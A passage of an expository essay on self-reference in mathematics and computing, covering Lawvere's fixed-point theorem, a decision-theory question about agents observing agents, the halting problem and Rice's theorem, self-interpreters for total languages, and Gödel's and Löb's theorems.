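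In 1975 Varela added a value for self-reference, which he called autonomous, to a formal calculus by the mathematician George Spencer-Brown. He later treated it as a third truth value besides true and false. Soto-Andrade and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which, like Scott's, reaches self-reference step by step as a limit.

The limit also bears on a problem raised by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A metabolism f turns raw materials into products, but its catalysts wear out, so the cell needs a process that rebuilds f. Something must then rebuild that process, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by assuming that only one rebuilding process was possible, but gave no concrete example where this holds. Letelier and colleagues let the regress continue and show that, in certain categories, its limit satisfies f(f) = f. This shows that the equation is consistent,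 but it is weak evidence about cells. The identity function in the lambda calculus also satisfies the equation, since applying it to itself gives the identity, but it does not describe a metabolism.

### Agents that observe agents

The converse came up again in decision theory, where the verdicts are probabilities. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that observes one other agent and then takes action A or B. The agent may randomise, so its policy is a function that gives its probability of taking action A for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant requires policies to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the observed agent changes the probability only slightly.

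The question is whether some space X of agents maps continuously onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. In terms of tables, let E(a, x) be the probability that agent a takes action A after observing x. The question is then whether E can be continuous and have every continuous policy as a row.

Such a space would suit a theory of agents that reason about one another. Every policy would belong to some agent, and agents could observe and reason about any agent, not just simpler ones. The space would also connect Lawvere's theorem to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point. If X existed, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's. Game theorists use theorems like Brouwer's to prove that equilibria exist.

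Diagonal arguments alone can't show that X is impossible, because every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Garrabrant suggests a quick way to check an attempted construction, which is to replace the interval with a circle. The construction must then fail, because rotating a circle moves every point.

A commenter on the post objects that continuity is a restrictive assumption. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. If the other player shows heads with probability p, the matching player does best by always showing heads when p is above 1/2 and tails when it is below. This best response jumps at 1/2, so agents with continuous policies can't play the game perfectly against every opponent.

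### Spaces that cannot work

Garrabrant had first asked for more: a homeomorphism between X and the space of its policies, which is a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that none can exist. With a homeomorphism, an agent's code would depend continuously on its policy. Lawvere's calculation would then choose a fixed point for every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself, and the choice would vary continuously with the map. This is impossible. For a small positive number ε, the map (1 − ε)x has only the fixed point 0, and (1 − ε)x + ε has only the fixed point 1. Both maps approach the identity as ε shrinks, so the fixed point chosen for the identity would have to be close to both 0 and 1.

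The same reasoning counts against the 1984 conjecture if "any structure" includes ordinary topological spaces. Suppose [0, 1] were a retract of a space D that is homeomorphic to the space of its own continuous self-maps, as D∞ is. For any continuous map g from the interval to itself, Lawvere's calculation would give a fixed point of the map s(g(r(d))) on D, and r would carry it back to a fixed point of g. Each step depends continuously on g, so this would again be a continuous choice of fixed points, which is impossible. The interval therefore has the fixed-point property but is not a retract of a reflexive domain in this strong sense. The argument leaves open a weaker sense, in which every continuous self-map of D has a code but the codes need not vary continuously with the maps. A comment on Garrabrant's post points out that if [0, 1] were a retract of a reflexive domain of this weaker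 kind, the answer to the question about agents would be yes.

Several results narrow down where X could be found. In the comments, David Simmons considers uniform continuity, which requires that for any given precision in the output, one level of precision in the input be enough everywhere in the space. No metric space has a uniformly continuous table that contains every uniformly continuous pattern. The proof builds a pattern that requires finer input than the table does, so the pattern can't be one of the table's rows. This version is relevant to agents that must compute their policies to a given precision with a fixed amount of work.

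Another follow-up, from January 2019, rules out manifolds (spaces such as lines, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and unions of countably many manifolds. The proof uses only an agent's verdicts on a sequence of points that converges to a limit. By continuity, these verdicts must converge too. A manifold consists of countably many compact pieces, and the patterns of verdicts that come from one compact piece all converge at a common rate. But close to any pattern there are others that converge as slowly as one likes. Each piece therefore supplies only a thin set of patterns, and Baire's category theorem shows that countably many such sets can't fill the space of all patterns.

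McCallum (2020) goes further in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, giving a negative answer for all spaces whose policies form a suitable space. McCallum supposes that X exists and moves the problem into a small model of arithmetic, which contains too few real numbers for Brouwer's theorem to hold. Lawvere's calculation would still produce a fixed point there, so a map without one would give a contradiction.

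This works only if the model contains a continuous map of [0, 1] that has no fixed point in the model, and in one dimension there is no such map. If a program can compute a continuous map f from the interval to itself, then some fixed point of f is also computable. This is immediate if a fraction is a fixed point. Otherwise f(x) differs from x at every fraction x, so a program can find out which is larger by computing f(x) precisely enough. Since f(0) is above 0 and f(1) is below 1, the program can compute a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. The model contains everything that is computable from the numbers in it, so it contains this fixed point. Some computable maps of a square have no computable fixed points, but Garrabrant's question is about an interval, and McCallum's proof does not settle it.

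### Two topologies on one set of agents

McCallum also proposes a variant in which the agents have one topology when they act and another when other agents observe them. Each agent is a string of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. An open set of acting agents can fix countably many digits at the start of the string, while a basic open set of observed agents fixes only finitely many digits. So the acting agents have the finer topology, which makes it easier for a map from them to be continuous.

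The proposal is a continuous map from the acting agents onto all continuous policies towards the observed ones. To recover Brouwer's theorem, McCallum adds a condition that makes each agent's verdict on itself continuous in the coarser topology too. Lawvere's proof needs this because the altered diagonal must be a permitted policy.

For the interval, the condition and the claim that every policy appears cannot both hold. The space of observed agents can be split into two disjoint open pieces, with self-verdicts below 2/3 on the first and above 1/3 on the second. The policy that assigns probability 1 to every agent in the first piece and 0 to every agent in the second is continuous, because the pieces are open and disjoint. But it differs from every agent's verdict on itself, so no agent can have this policy, since an agent that did would have to match it when judging itself.

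Without the condition, a continuous map onto the policies is easy to get, because a fine enough topology on the acting agents makes every map continuous. But then the diagonal may not be a permitted policy, and Lawvere's proof no longer applies. McCallum also acknowledges that the space of agents may be too large for practical use.

The two-piece argument also applies to Garrabrant's original question. It rules out any compact space of agents that can be split, for any two points, into two open pieces with one point in each, such as the space of infinite strings of 0s and 1s. On such a space, a policy can jump from 0 to 1 and still be continuous. Requiring continuous policies therefore blocks diagonal arguments only if the space of agents is sufficiently connected.

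### A setting in which the interval has a complete table

One can also change the mathematics in which the question is asked. A 2018 follow-up to Garrabrant's post uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult them and may answer at random. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) uses a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic. In this topos, the whole numbers map onto the Hilbert cube, the set of all infinite sequences of numbers from 0 to 1. Each sequence gives a verdict on every whole number, so there is a table with whole numbers as both rows and columns that contains every pattern of verdicts. Brouwer's theorem then follows immediately from Lawvere's, in every finite dimension and for the Hilbert cube itself.

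This seems to contradict Cantor, who proved that no list contains all the real numbers. One version of his proof finds a number missing from a list by starting with an interval and repeatedly choosing a smaller one inside it that excludes the next number on the list. A program can do this with approximations of the listed numbers. But when a listed number lies near the middle of the interval, either choice would work, and the program's choice may depend on which approximations it receives. The same list can therefore lead to different missing numbers.

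Bauer and Hanson count only programs that produce the same number from every representation of the list. They use a list that the logician Joseph Miller constructed. If the n-th program computes the same number between 0 and 1 from every representation of this list, that number is the list's n-th entry. A program meant to compute a number missing from the list therefore either gives different results for different representations or gives a number that is on the list.

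The law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, fails in this universe, and so does the axiom of countable choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once. For two real numbers x and y, one can still assert that x ≤ y or x ≥ y, but not in general that x = y or x ≠ y. No function from real numbers to real numbers has a jump, though Bauer and Hanson leave open whether all such functions are continuous. The operation with a jump at 1/2 that made numerical verdicts fail among ordinary sets does not exist there, and neither does the best response in Matching Pennies.

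## Can a program decide whether its own answers are correct?

The assessors in the last section's complete tables often give no verdict. If an assessor always gives a verdict, a program can make that verdict wrong by doing the opposite, as Sifnaios's system Z does. Ordinary programs don't need a special instruction like ASK to do this, because they can send their own text to the assessor.

### A program that contradicts its assessor

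Let ASSESS be a program that reads the text of any program and predicts whether that program will correctly answer the question "Is 7 prime?" The right answer is "yes". Now consider this program:

```
program CONTRARY:
    verdict = ASSESS(text of CONTRARY)
    if verdict is "correct":
        answer "no"
    otherwise:
        answer "yes"
```

If ASSESS's verdict is "correct", CONTRARY answers "no", which is wrong. If the verdict is "incorrect", CONTRARY answers "yes", which is right. Either way, ASSESS misjudges CONTRARY's answer. If ASSESS and CONTRARY are two parts of one system, the system misjudges its own answer.

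CONTRARY needs a way to get hold of its own text. The Open Logic Project's *The Fixed-Point Theorem* gives a recipe that uses a function called diag. This function takes a piece of text and replaces each x in it with the whole original text in quotation marks. The following program then prints exactly itself:

```
print(diag('print(diag(x))'))
```

Replacing "print" with another operation gives a program that applies that operation to its own text. For CONTRARY, the operation is "run ASSESS on this text and do the opposite".

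If ASSESS always gives the same verdict on the same text, there are only three ways out:

- **ASSESS is wrong** about CONTRARY.
- **ASSESS doesn't decide.** It runs forever or returns something like "don't know".
- **CONTRARY can't consult ASSESS.** For example, ASSESS may need more time than CONTRARY has, or the language of CONTRARY may be too weak to express it.

The obvious version of ASSESS, which runs the program and compares its answer with "yes", never finishes when given CONTRARY. It runs CONTRARY, which calls ASSESS, which runs CONTRARY again, and so on. A time limit would stop the loop, but ASSESS would then have to return something. Both "correct" and "incorrect" would be false, so only "don't know" avoids an error, though it would leave a table of verdicts incomplete.

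ASSESS fails because CONTRARY's answer depends on the verdict. Once CONTRARY has answered, checking the answer is easy.

### The halting problem

The same argument shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Christopher Strachey (1965) published a short version in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, having forgotten the details of a proof that Turing explained to him in 1953. Let T be an assessor meant to return "true" for programs that stop and "false" for programs that don't. Strachey's program P runs T on P itself, then loops forever if T returns "true" and stops if T returns "false", so T is wrong about P in either case.

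A partial assessor runs the program and reports "stops" if the program stops. Its reports are always correct, but it never gives an answer for programs that run forever.

A better assessor could also recognise many programs that run forever, for example by detecting that a program has returned to an earlier state. But it can't recognise all of them without making mistakes. For any assessor that is never wrong, we can write a program that stops if and only if the assessor reports that this program runs forever. The assessor can't report this, because the program would then stop and the report would be false. So the program runs forever, and the assessor never reports it. Anyone who knows that the assessor is never wrong can work out that the program runs forever.

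### From halting to "always correct"

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input and whether it outputs anything at all. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. One such property is always answering correctly whether a number is prime.

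We can prove this case directly from the halting problem. Higuchi uses the same method for the question of whether a program always returns zero. Given any program P, write a program Q that works as follows:

1. When Q receives a number n, it first runs P and ignores P's output.
2. If P stops, Q tries every smaller divisor of n and answers whether n is prime.

Q answers every question correctly if P stops, and never answers anything if P runs forever. An assessor that could decide whether Q always answers correctly could therefore decide whether P stops. It would need only Q's text and wouldn't have to run Q.

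Q fails by staying silent, but the problem remains even for programs that always answer. Let R be a program that, given n, runs P for only n steps. If P has not stopped by then, R correctly answers whether n is prime. If P has stopped, R gives the wrong answer. R always answers, and its answers are all correct exactly when P never stops, so deciding whether R is always correct would again decide whether P stops.

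If R ever gives a wrong answer, we will eventually find one by checking its answers for 1, 2, 3 and so on. But no number of tests can establish that R is always right, because P might stop one step after the last test.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a particular character, or to questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. For example, one can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps.

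### What remains possible

These theorems are about assessors that have to be right about every program. It is still possible to prove that one particular program is always right. For example, the prime checker that tries every smaller divisor is correct by the definition of a prime number. A program can also search through all possible proofs and report "always correct" when it finds a proof that the program being assessed is always right. If the proof system is sound, the search never gives a false verdict, but it may go on forever.

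Another option is to restrict the programs to those in which every loop has its number of repetitions set before it begins. These programs always stop, so an assessor can answer "stops" every time. But their correctness is still undecidable, because R can be written in this way. It runs P for n steps, and n is known at the start.

Even a class of programs for which halting is undecidable can contain many programs that are easy to judge. Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer, are an example. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its action at each step depends on the symbol it reads and on which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n instructions, each of which leads to one of the n states or to a halt. If we choose these destinations at random, the chance that no instruction leads to a halt is (n/(n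 + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. A machine with no instruction that leads to a halt can never halt, and we can tell this by reading its instructions.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* builds on this calculation to prove that, for machines whose tape has a left edge, a fast program can decide halting for a share of the n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows. This is because almost all of these machines run off the left edge of the tape. We can therefore infer little from this result about programs that people write for a purpose.

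Mathematicians have also settled whether every machine halts in a class that is much harder than random machines would suggest. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders, which are programs that read a Turing machine and return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each decider specialises in one kind of endless behaviour, so a machine that one can't classify may be easy for another. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with a different set of deciders to decide halting for 181,385,789 machines with five states and two symbols, all starting on a blank tape. The proof has been checked by the proof assistant Coq.

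Among the five-state machines that halt, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. We can now test whether any five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. A corresponding limit exists for every number of states, but no program can compute them all, since that would solve the halting problem.

Programs that people write fall somewhere in between. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 programs in the language C from a competition for verification tools. The models had to say whether each program stops on every input, and they could answer "unknown". The competition's scoring makes guessing expensive:

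| Verdict | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "stops" | +2 | −32 |
| "does not stop", with a valid description of an endless run | +1 | −16 |
| "does not stop", without one | 0 | −16 |
| "unknown" | 0 | 0 |

Under these rules, answering "stops" has a higher expected score than answering "unknown" only if the probability of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%. The same threshold applies to "does not stop" if the description is valid.

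The team made the models more cautious by taking ten answers to each question and counting any disagreement as "unknown". This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546. GPT-5 scored 3,520 with this method, behind only the best of the specialised tools. But it gave a valid description of an endless run for only 41.4% of the non-stopping programs it identified correctly. A model can therefore be right about most programs in a sample without being able to prove many of its answers.

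### Programs with a time limit

Every real computation has limited time. If all programs must stop within T steps, the original halting problem no longer arises. The remaining question is whether an assessor can predict, within the same limit, what all these programs will do.

Suppose ASSESS is always right about whether a program stops within T steps. A new version of CONTRARY runs ASSESS on its own code. If ASSESS outputs "stops within T steps", CONTRARY keeps running past step T. Otherwise, it stops at once. Let c be the number of steps CONTRARY needs in addition to those ASSESS takes.

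1. The verdict "stops within T steps" would be false, because CONTRARY would keep running.
2. So ASSESS must return the other verdict, and CONTRARY then stops as soon as it receives it.
3. If ASSESS took T − c steps or fewer, CONTRARY would stop by step T, and this verdict would be false too.
4. So ASSESS must take more than T − c steps.

An assessor that is right about all programs with limit T therefore has almost no time to spare within that limit. If it works by running the other program, it usually exceeds the limit, because tracking that program's steps takes extra steps.

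The size of c depends on the length of ASSESS, because CONTRARY has to write out its own text, which includes the text of ASSESS. If ASSESS consists mostly of a huge table of stored verdicts, c can be larger than T, and the argument rules out nothing. An assessor can therefore be fast and right about all programs up to a certain length if it is much longer than they are.

Giving the assessor more time also helps. If it takes ten steps to simulate one step of another program, an assessor with slightly more than 10T steps can correctly judge every program limited to T steps. It still can't correctly judge every program that has its own, larger limit. The time hierarchy theorem is a general result of this kind. It shows that programs with sufficiently more time can decide questions that no program can decide within the original limit.

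Many individual programs are easy to predict without running them. A program that counts to a billion and stops needs at least a billion steps, but its short text makes clear what it will do. A program can also be right about itself, for example by printing "I will stop within 1,000 steps" and then doing so.

### Iterated self-certification

Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, argues that machines with a time limit cannot certify themselves. The construction keeps a record of whether a machine M has halted by step 0, by step 1, by step 2 and so on. Each entry is 1 (yes), 0 (no) or ⊥ (not yet known). An operator F adds one more step to the record. If M halts at step 2, applying F again and again to an empty record gives:

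| Times F is applied | by step 0 | by step 1 | by step 2 | by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 1 | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ⊥ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sung proves that no finite record is a fixed point of F, because F always adds an entry. The only record that F leaves unchanged is the infinite one that the finite records approach. Scott used this kind of limit to build reflexive domains.

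The mathematics of F is sound, but it shows less than the paper suggests. An ordinary program can compute any entry of the infinite record by running M for k steps to find the entry for step k, although Sung describes the record as the work of a machine with unlimited time. But no program can decide, for every M, whether a 1 ever appears in the record.

The claim about self-certification depends on a lemma that any machine that correctly decides whether a machine A halts within T steps needs at least T + 1 steps. This is false for a single machine A, because the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", and some machine simply prints that answer. Sung's proof assumes that, because A is arbitrary, the only way to find out what A does at step T is to follow all the steps before it. From the lemma, Sung concludes that a machine with limit T can't decide whether it will itself halt by step T. But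 the program that correctly predicts its own stopping shows that a limit on assessing all machines doesn't apply to each machine separately. The argument with CONTRARY avoids this mistake because it applies only to assessors that are right about every program.

Sung also connects the result to Lawvere's theorem, arguing that a bounded machine's states can't represent all the functions on those states. But this is true of any set with at least two elements, whatever the time limit.

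In this paper, "certification" means determining whether a machine halts within a given number of steps. This is not reliability in the ordinary sense, since a machine that halts immediately and answers every question wrong would pass.

### A language that can run its own programs

Sometimes the programming language itself prevents a program like CONTRARY from consulting its assessor, but it is easy to misjudge when this happens. For example, people long believed, mistakenly, that a language in which every program stops cannot have a self-interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs in the language in which it is itself written.

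The usual argument is by diagonalization. Suppose u(p, x) runs the program with code p on the input x, and always stops. Then d(x) = u(x, x) + 1 defines a program d in the language, with some code k. Since u(k, k) is the result of running d on k, d(k) = d(k) + 1, which is impossible. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because d(k) can run forever.

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) nevertheless built a self-interpreter for Fω, a language in which every program stops. Every expression in Fω has a type, which determines how it can be used. For example, a function that expects a number won't accept text. The code of a program also has a type, which depends on the program's type.

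In the expression u(x, x), x is both the code of a program and the input to that program. Érdi (2015), in a talk also called *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, explains that the argument fails here because the interpreter, the program d and the code of d may all have valid types even if applying d to its own code isn't a valid expression. Verkleij (2021), in *A Study In Meta*, proves that it can't be valid. The supposed impossibility proof assumes that any program can take any program's code as its input, which is true when all codes are numbers but false for Brown and Palsberg's codes. Building on work by Andrej Bauer, Verkleij also shows that this assumption is essential, because a language of this kind has no self-interpreter if all codes have the same type.

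The simpler of Brown and Palsberg's two interpreters works in three steps:

1. To turn a program into a code, put a placeholder in front of every function that the program applies. The functions then can't run, so the code is inert data.
2. To run the code, replace each placeholder with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.
3. The original program reappears and runs as usual.

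How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. In Érdi's example, an interpreter of Brown and Palsberg's kind turns the text "3 + 5" into the sum 3 + 5, which the language then evaluates. A self-reducer would have to turn the text "3 + 5" into the text "8". In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) found that Brown and Palsberg's conditions are so weak that almost any language of this kind can meet them if it can encode numbers and pairs. He therefore called for a better definition.

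Verkleij shows that self-reducers have a similar problem. Each program's code can include the program's final result, so the self-reducer only has to read it off. All the work then happens when someone produces the code. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown instead gives the self-reducer a limited budget, called fuel.

Interpreters in everyday use receive programs as text and check the types themselves. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, consider an interpreter for Fω that does this and returns an error message when a program's types don't fit. All codes now have the same type, so the program that applies a code to itself is valid again, and the contradiction returns. Fω therefore can't have such an interpreter, at least if the interpreter comes with a function that joins the code of a program to the code of its input. Ding and Zhang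 stress that this doesn't contradict Brown and Palsberg's result, because the two use different definitions of a self-interpreter.

A self-interpreter, where one exists, runs programs but doesn't check whether their answers are correct. The program R, whose answers are always correct exactly when P never stops, can be written in Fω. So no program in any language can decide, for every program in Fω, whether that program's answers are always correct.

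## Can a reasoner prove that whatever it proves is true?

Before relying on a program that searches for proofs, we would like a proof that its proof system is sound. Gödel and the logician Martin Löb showed that a large class of theories cannot prove their own soundness.

Let T be a theory whose axioms can be recognised by a machine and include those of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of adding and multiplying whole numbers.

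### A sentence about its own code

The program CONTRARY gets hold of its own text through a function that puts a piece of text inside itself. The diagonal lemma does the same for sentences of arithmetic, using their code numbers. Let A(x) be any property of numbers that T's language can express. Then there is a sentence D such that T proves:

> D if and only if A(the code of D).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives a short proof:

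1. Take a formula with a gap in it and put a number in the gap. This is a mechanical operation on text, so there is a matching calculation on codes, which T can carry out.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of the code of the sentence we get by putting x in the gap of the formula with code x".
3. B also has a gap and a code. Call the code k, and let D be B(k), the sentence we get by putting k in B's gap.
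4. D is true exactly if A holds of the code of the sentence we get by putting k in the gap of the formula with code k. But that formula is B, so that sentence is D. T can do this calculation, so it proves the equivalence.

Most such sentences are not paradoxical. For example, if A(x) is "x is even", then D is equivalent to "the code of D is even", and T can prove or refute D by computing its code.

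The lemma guarantees only that T proves D and "A(the code of D)" equivalent, not that they mean the same. They are different sentences with different codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* therefore warns against taking it literally when people describe D, as they often do, as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A.

### Truth and provability

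Suppose T's language had a full truth predicate, a formula True(x) such that T proves "True(the code of S) if and only if S" for every sentence S of the language. The diagonal lemma, applied to "x is not true", gives a sentence U that T proves equivalent to "U is not true". By assumption, T also proves U equivalent to "U is true", so T is inconsistent. Therefore a consistent theory of this kind has no full truth predicate for its own language, a result known as Alfred Tarski's theorem.

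The theorem allows weaker kinds of truth predicate. Higuchi notes that a richer language can define truth for T's language, and that T's own language can have a predicate that defines truth for only some of its sentences.

T can express provability, because checking a proof is a calculation on codes. Arithmetic can therefore define the set of provable sentences but, by an argument like Tarski's, not the set of true ones, so the two sets differ. If everything T proves is true, some truths must be unprovable in T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first found incompleteness this way in 1930, while trying to prove that a stronger theory was consistent. He then worked to remove truth from the argument, because some philosophers around him thought truth was a suspect or even meaningless notion.

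Tarski's theorem also prevents T from expressing its own soundness, "everything T proves is true", as a single sentence, because T cannot define "true" for its own sentences. Logicians instead use the reflection principle, which contains the sentence "if T proves P, then P" for each sentence P.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □P stands for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T proves P", and → means "if … then". The instance of the reflection principle for P is □P → P.

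In 1952 Leon Henkin considered a sentence H that T proves equivalent to □H, the statement that T proves H, and asked whether T proves H. The answer isn't obvious, since H could be both true and provable or both false and unprovable. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that T does prove H. The paper also contains a more general result, which Löb credited to an anonymous referee who was in fact Henkin.

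> **Löb's theorem.** If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T proves □H → H, because that is half of the equivalence, so T proves H.

The proof uses three facts about provability, called the derivability conditions:

- **C1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P. A proof is a finite text, and T can check it.
- **C2.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). To get a proof of Q, put the proofs of P → Q and P together and add Q as the last line.
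- **C3.** T proves □P → □□P. This is C1 again, but now as something T itself proves.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* says that C3 takes about a dozen tedious pages to establish for PA, while the other two are fairly easy.

The book compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim at all, such as the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "Santa Claus exists if S is true." Suppose S is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that Santa Claus exists if S is true, which is what S states. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof has the same structure, but it replaces truth, which T cannot express, with provability.

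Suppose T proves □P → P. Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "if the sentence with code x is provable, then P". This gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. T then proves each of these lines:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | C1 applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | C2 applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | C2 applied to line 3 |
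| 5 | □L → □□L | C3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | line 8 and the diagonal lemma |
| 10 | □L | C1 applied to line 9 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 show that a proof of L could be turned into a proof of P. They hold for every P, including false ones. The assumption that T's proofs of P can be trusted first appears at line 7, and T proves P four lines later.

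### How much of its own soundness a theory can prove

Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to "T does not prove ⊥", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves ⊥. So if T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

When P is ⊥, the sentence L in the proof is equivalent to "L is not provable". Gödel used this sentence, usually called G, to prove the first incompleteness theorem. If T proved G, it would prove □G by C1, and also "not □G" by the equivalence. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to "G is not provable", G is true.

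The converse of Löb's theorem is easy to prove. If T proves P, it also proves □P → P, because P implies any conditional that ends in P. So T proves the instance of the reflection principle for P exactly when it proves P. For example, PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4.

Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of whole numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches 0. Mathematicians have proved it by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Kirby and Paris showed that PA does not prove it. It follows that PA also does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". That statement is true, and anyone who trusts PA would accept it without knowing anything about Goodstein's sequences.

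A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own reflection principle for all sentences. It can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it already proves P, so the implication adds nothing. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, describes the problem this creates for an agent that wants to approve a successor's proofs before anyone has found them.

If T is sound, the instances that T cannot prove are still true, and their unprovability is no reason to doubt them. A consistent theory can also prove something false about its own consistency. If set theory is consistent, one example is set theory with the added axiom "set theory contains a contradiction". The enlarged theory has all the axioms of set theory, so it proves that it is inconsistent too, and therefore refutes the instance of its own reflection principle for ⊥.

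### What Lawvere's calculation does not supply

The diagonal lemma fits Lawvere's table fairly well. The rows are formulas with a gap, the columns are the codes of those formulas, and each entry is the sentence we get by putting the column's code in the row's gap. The operation on entries turns a sentence S into "A(the code of S)". The calculation needs only one row, which the formula B provides, and it gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the one the operation turns it into.

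Part of the argument is still specific to arithmetic. T must be able to calculate the code of a sentence after a substitution, since otherwise the row for B would be missing. Lawvere also treated equivalent formulas as one, which causes a difficulty because, as Higuchi points out, equivalent formulas can have different codes. If the first of two such formulas has code n, then "the code is n" is true of the first and false of the second, so the operation can turn equivalent inputs into sentences that are not equivalent. The proof of the lemma avoids this by working with the formulas themselves.

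Tarski's theorem needs little more than the lemma and the fact that negation has no fixed point. Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem also need C2 and C3, which are facts about proofs. Higuchi therefore warns that renaming the operation in Lawvere's theorem is not enough to get the second theorem.

An alternative definition of provability, which J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936, shows why. A sentence is provable in Rosser's sense if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code proves its negation. If T is consistent, the extra clause excludes nothing, so exactly the same sentences are provable in both senses. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense:

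1. T has a proof that 0 is not equal to 1. Let m be its code.
2. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code above m would not count, because the proof with code m comes first.
3. Only finitely many codes are below m. T can check them one by one and confirm that none belongs to a proof of 0 = 1.

So T proves the statement of "consistency" that uses Rosser's definition, but not the one that uses the ordinary definition. A table that records only which sentences are provable is the same under both definitions, so no argument from that table alone could establish the second theorem. The ordinary definition satisfies C1, C2 and C3, but Rosser's must violate at least one of them, since otherwise the second theorem would apply to it.

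The three conditions don't define provability, however, because other properties also satisfy them. One example, from an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, is "x is the code of a sentence". For this property, the counterpart of the second theorem is that a consistent T cannot prove that "0 = 1" is not a sentence, which is unsurprising because "0 = 1" is a sentence.

### Why a proof of one's own consistency would be poor evidence

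If a theory proves its own consistency, that proof gives someone who doubts the theory no reason to stop doubting it, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the statement of its own consistency. If Gödel's theorem covers the theory, the proof shows that the theory is inconsistent, because no consistent theory covered by the theorem can prove its own consistency.

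The second theorem matters more for what one theory can prove about another. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped to justify strong theories, such as set theory, by proving them consistent in a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. But set theory can prove whatever such a weaker theory proves. If the weaker theory proved set theory consistent, set theory would prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. A stronger theory can prove set theory consistent, but anyone who doubts set theory will probably doubt the stronger theory too. The proof about the Lean checker con-leche has a similar limitation, because it assumes that set theory is consistent.

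The theorem concerns proofs within one theory, so it doesn't rule out having good reasons to believe that theory consistent. There are also several substitutes for a proof of one's own soundness.

### Do mathematicians know that they are sound?

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that a person who sets out a system of axioms and rules can't consistently claim to perceive with certainty that all of them are correct and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. Someone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical fact that the system doesn't prove.

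The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer could do what human mathematicians do. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two arguments in the book. In one, Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures human mathematical reasoning. He argues that mathematicians could then see that F's axioms are true and its rules valid, so they would know that F is sound. They would therefore know that F's Gödel sentence is true, even though F cannot prove it. Chalmers replies that F might be something like a simulation of a whole brain. Such a system might not have a readable list of axioms and rules, so we might be unable to tell whether it is sound.

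Chalmers takes the other argument more seriously, because it doesn't require anyone to examine F:

1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound.
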